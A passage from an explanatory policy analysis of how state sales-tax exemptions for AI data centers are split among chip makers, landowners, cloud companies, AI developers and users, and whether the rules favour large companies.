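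| Who keeps it | Chips are scarcest and chip makers raise prices | Sites with power are scarcest | Supply is ample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 70 | 10 | 5 |
| Builder and equipment makers | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Landowner | 5 | 30 | 3 |
| Cloud company | 18 | 45 | 18 |
| AI developer | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| User | 1 | 2 | 54 |

When sites with power are scarcest, suppliers take half of each dollar of tax breaks, which leaves the cloud company 50 cents. The company can't offer much more computing at any price, so its supply elasticity, s, might be 0.1. If the elasticity of demand, d, is 0.9, developers get a tenth of the 50 cents, and they pass on 2 of their 5 cents to users. When supply is ample, the cloud company has 90 cents left. If s is 4 and d is 1, it passes on 80 percent, or 72 cents, to developers, who pass on three-quarters of that, or 54 cents, to users.

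### Where the dollar probably stops in 2026

Chip makers could keep a large share of the tax savings. Nvidia's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 70 percent in late 2025. Its gross profit made up roughly 29 percent of all spending on AI data centers, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report on research by the brokerage Bernstein. Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at $35 billion, so Nvidia's gross profit was about $10 billion per gigawatt. A 6 percent sales tax on the computing hardware would have been about $1.2 billion, which Nvidia could have covered with an eighth of that profit.

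That margin is evidence that Nvidia has pricing power, but not that it raised its prices because of the exemptions. Long waits for chips would suggest it didn't. If buyers are waiting at the current price, Nvidia is already charging less than some of them would pay, so a tax saving doesn't force the price up.

Buyers that have an alternative to Nvidia can also keep more of the money. Bernstein put the margin on custom chips, such as those Google designs, at around 50 percent. A chip that costs $3,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 70 percent margin and $6,000 at a 50 percent margin. The exemption saves the buyer $600 at the higher price and $360 at the lower one, so it is worth more to companies that depend on Nvidia.

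Landowners have probably received only a small share of the tax savings at large sites. Amazon paid $169 million for its 800 acres in King George County, Virginia, or about $210,000 an acre. The sales tax on the first servers for a gigawatt site would be about $1.4 billion. If Amazon built a gigawatt there, the entire land price would equal about 12 percent of that saving, so the seller's share could not be larger. Sites that already have permits and a grid connection sell for more, and part of their price may reflect the tax break.

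Cloud contracts determine how the cloud company and the developer split the rest. If a contract fixes the rent for several years, the cloud company gains or loses from any tax change until the contract ends. If the cloud company bills the developer separately for taxes, the developer gains or loses instead. Companies rarely publish these terms.

When a cloud company uses its own sites, it has already bought the land and secured the power, so only its chip suppliers can take much of the tax saving on replacement servers. Google and Meta train their own models in their own data centers, so they don't have to bargain with a developer. In 2026, the companies that own the servers probably keep the largest share, and chip makers take most of the rest.

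### Do the savings make AI cheaper?

Walczak argues that companies pass a tax on servers along to consumers, which implies that they also pass along the savings from an exemption. This is a reasonable prediction for a market in which companies can add capacity freely, but Walczak argues from theory and doesn't measure how much of the savings companies pass along.

By the earlier estimate, losing the exemptions would cost Anthropic at most about 2.2 percent of its revenue. Even if Anthropic raised prices enough to cover all of that, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about 44 cents, which users would barely notice.

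In 2026 developers faced little pressure to pass on even that much. Customers wanted far more computing than developers could supply, so a price cut would mostly have added to the unmet demand. A developer that is losing money also has good reason to use any saving to reduce its losses.

Most users who benefit from a state's tax break live outside that state. An AI subscription costs the same in Virginia as in California, but Virginia's taxpayers pay for Virginia's exemption. Virginia has less than 3 percent of the US population, so its residents would get only a small part of any price cut the state paid for.

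### Are the savings pure profit for the hyperscalers?

Critics often call the tax breaks a gift to companies that don't need them. The Commonwealth Institute points out that Amazon paid 1.4 percent of its profits in federal tax in 2025 and Meta 3.6 percent. These low rates are good evidence that the companies could afford a sales tax, but they are irrelevant to whether the companies share the savings with suppliers and customers.

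A better argument comes from a Microsoft executive, who told The New York Times that he couldn't think of a site choice "decided on a set of tax incentives," according to Policy Matters Ohio (2026), a think tank that wants to end Ohio's exemption. If Microsoft would have built in the same places anyway, states gave up tax revenue without gaining any additional data centers.

Microsoft has acted differently at other times. In 2009 it moved its Azure cloud servers out of Washington, citing "local tax laws," ProPublica reported. In March 2026 it joined Google, Amazon and Meta in a letter urging Ohio's House speaker not to end the exemption for new agreements. The companies wrote that ending it could "significantly impair the ability to finance, construct and secure tenants," according to the Ohio public radio station WYSO (2026).

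These statements can both be true. When nearly every state has an exemption, it rarely determines which of two sites a company chooses, but a state without one may lose projects. The letter also suggests that tenants get some of the benefit, because a landlord would have trouble finding tenants only if the tenants expected to bear the tax. But the companies were lobbying and gave no figures.

"Pure profit" is also too strong because companies can deduct sales tax from their taxable income, so saving on sales tax raises their income tax. A profitable company keeps at most 79 cents of each dollar it saves, before chip makers or landowners take a share. The claim is most accurate for an existing site that a hyperscaler owns and would have kept anyway. Shortages of chips and power also make it more accurate, because they limit how much the company could build with the extra money.

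### Evidence that would settle it

No published study appears to have measured how the tax savings are split among these companies. The closest research, on factory subsidies, found that companies gained much more from the bidding than states did, but it didn't measure how much of that gain reached the companies' suppliers and customers.

Price changes after a repeal would be the most direct evidence of who benefits. If all states ended their exemptions and the rent for AI chips rose by about 4 percent, that would mean users and developers had been getting the benefit. If rents stayed the same and cloud companies' margins fell, the cloud companies had been keeping it. A fall in chip prices would mean chip makers had been taking a share.

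A repeal in one state can't provide this test for chip rents. Developers can rent computing in any state, so a cloud company in Ohio can't charge more than one in Virginia. If Ohio repealed its tax break, the Ohio company's profits would fall regardless of who had been benefiting from the tax breaks nationally.

Researchers could still learn about land and leases from one state's repeal. They could compare the prices of sites with power on either side of Ohio's borders, before and after the pause. Washington's tax on replacement servers offers another test. If landlords there cut their rents to keep tenants, they are bearing part of the tax. Lease and computing contracts would be even more useful, since they specify who pays when a tax changes. AI prices are a poor guide, because new models and chips change them by much more than 2 percent a year.

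### Do the tax breaks favor large companies?

Most states set a minimum investment that small companies can't meet alone. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers cost $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Ohio's $100 million minimum pays for roughly 3 megawatts, Virginia's $150 million for 4, and Illinois's $250 million for 7. The largest training sites are more than a hundred times that size, so the minimums don't favor one frontier developer over another.

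They matter more to a startup or a regional cloud company that wants to own its servers. Texas has the strictest rules because it doesn't let several tenants share an exemption. The table shows the tax on $10 million of servers there, assuming a 6.25 percent state rate and a 2 percent local rate.

| Buyer in Texas | Tax on $10 million of servers |
|---|---|
| Small company in a shared building | $825,000 |
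| Single occupant of a site with at least $200 million of investment | $200,000 |
| Single occupant of a site with at least $500 million of investment | None |

The larger sites must also meet size and job requirements, and the largest must contract for at least 20 megawatts of power. A small company can avoid the tax by renting computing from a cloud company that qualifies, but this strengthens the cloud company's position. In Virginia or Illinois, it can instead put its own servers in a landlord's qualifying building. Extending the exemption to tenants is therefore a simple way to make it fairer without repealing it.

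Old agreements may distort competition more than the minimums do. Between 2014 and 2018, Amazon, Meta and Google each signed a deal with Ohio that exempts any data center they build in the state from sales tax for up to 40 years if they meet their investment targets, according to *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026), a cleveland.com article. Ohio's pause doesn't affect these deals. A newcomer paying 7 percent sales tax would have yearly costs about 5 percent higher than Amazon's at an identical site.

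Virginia could end up in a similar position after 2035. As of December 2024, Amazon was the only company that could keep the exemption past 2035, though JLARC reported that others might be interested. JLARC suggested that if the state moved to a partial exemption, it should apply the same terms to Amazon to keep competition fair. Washington also favors early applicants, by issuing only six certificates for each type of data center in the order that companies apply.

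A 5 percent difference in the cost of a site is a small disadvantage for an AI developer. A newcomer can build in another state or rent from a company that has an old agreement. If the rent is 50 percent above the owner's costs, that markup hurts a developer without its own data centers much more than the tax does. Google and Meta would keep the advantage of owning data centers over OpenAI and Anthropic even if every state taxed every server.
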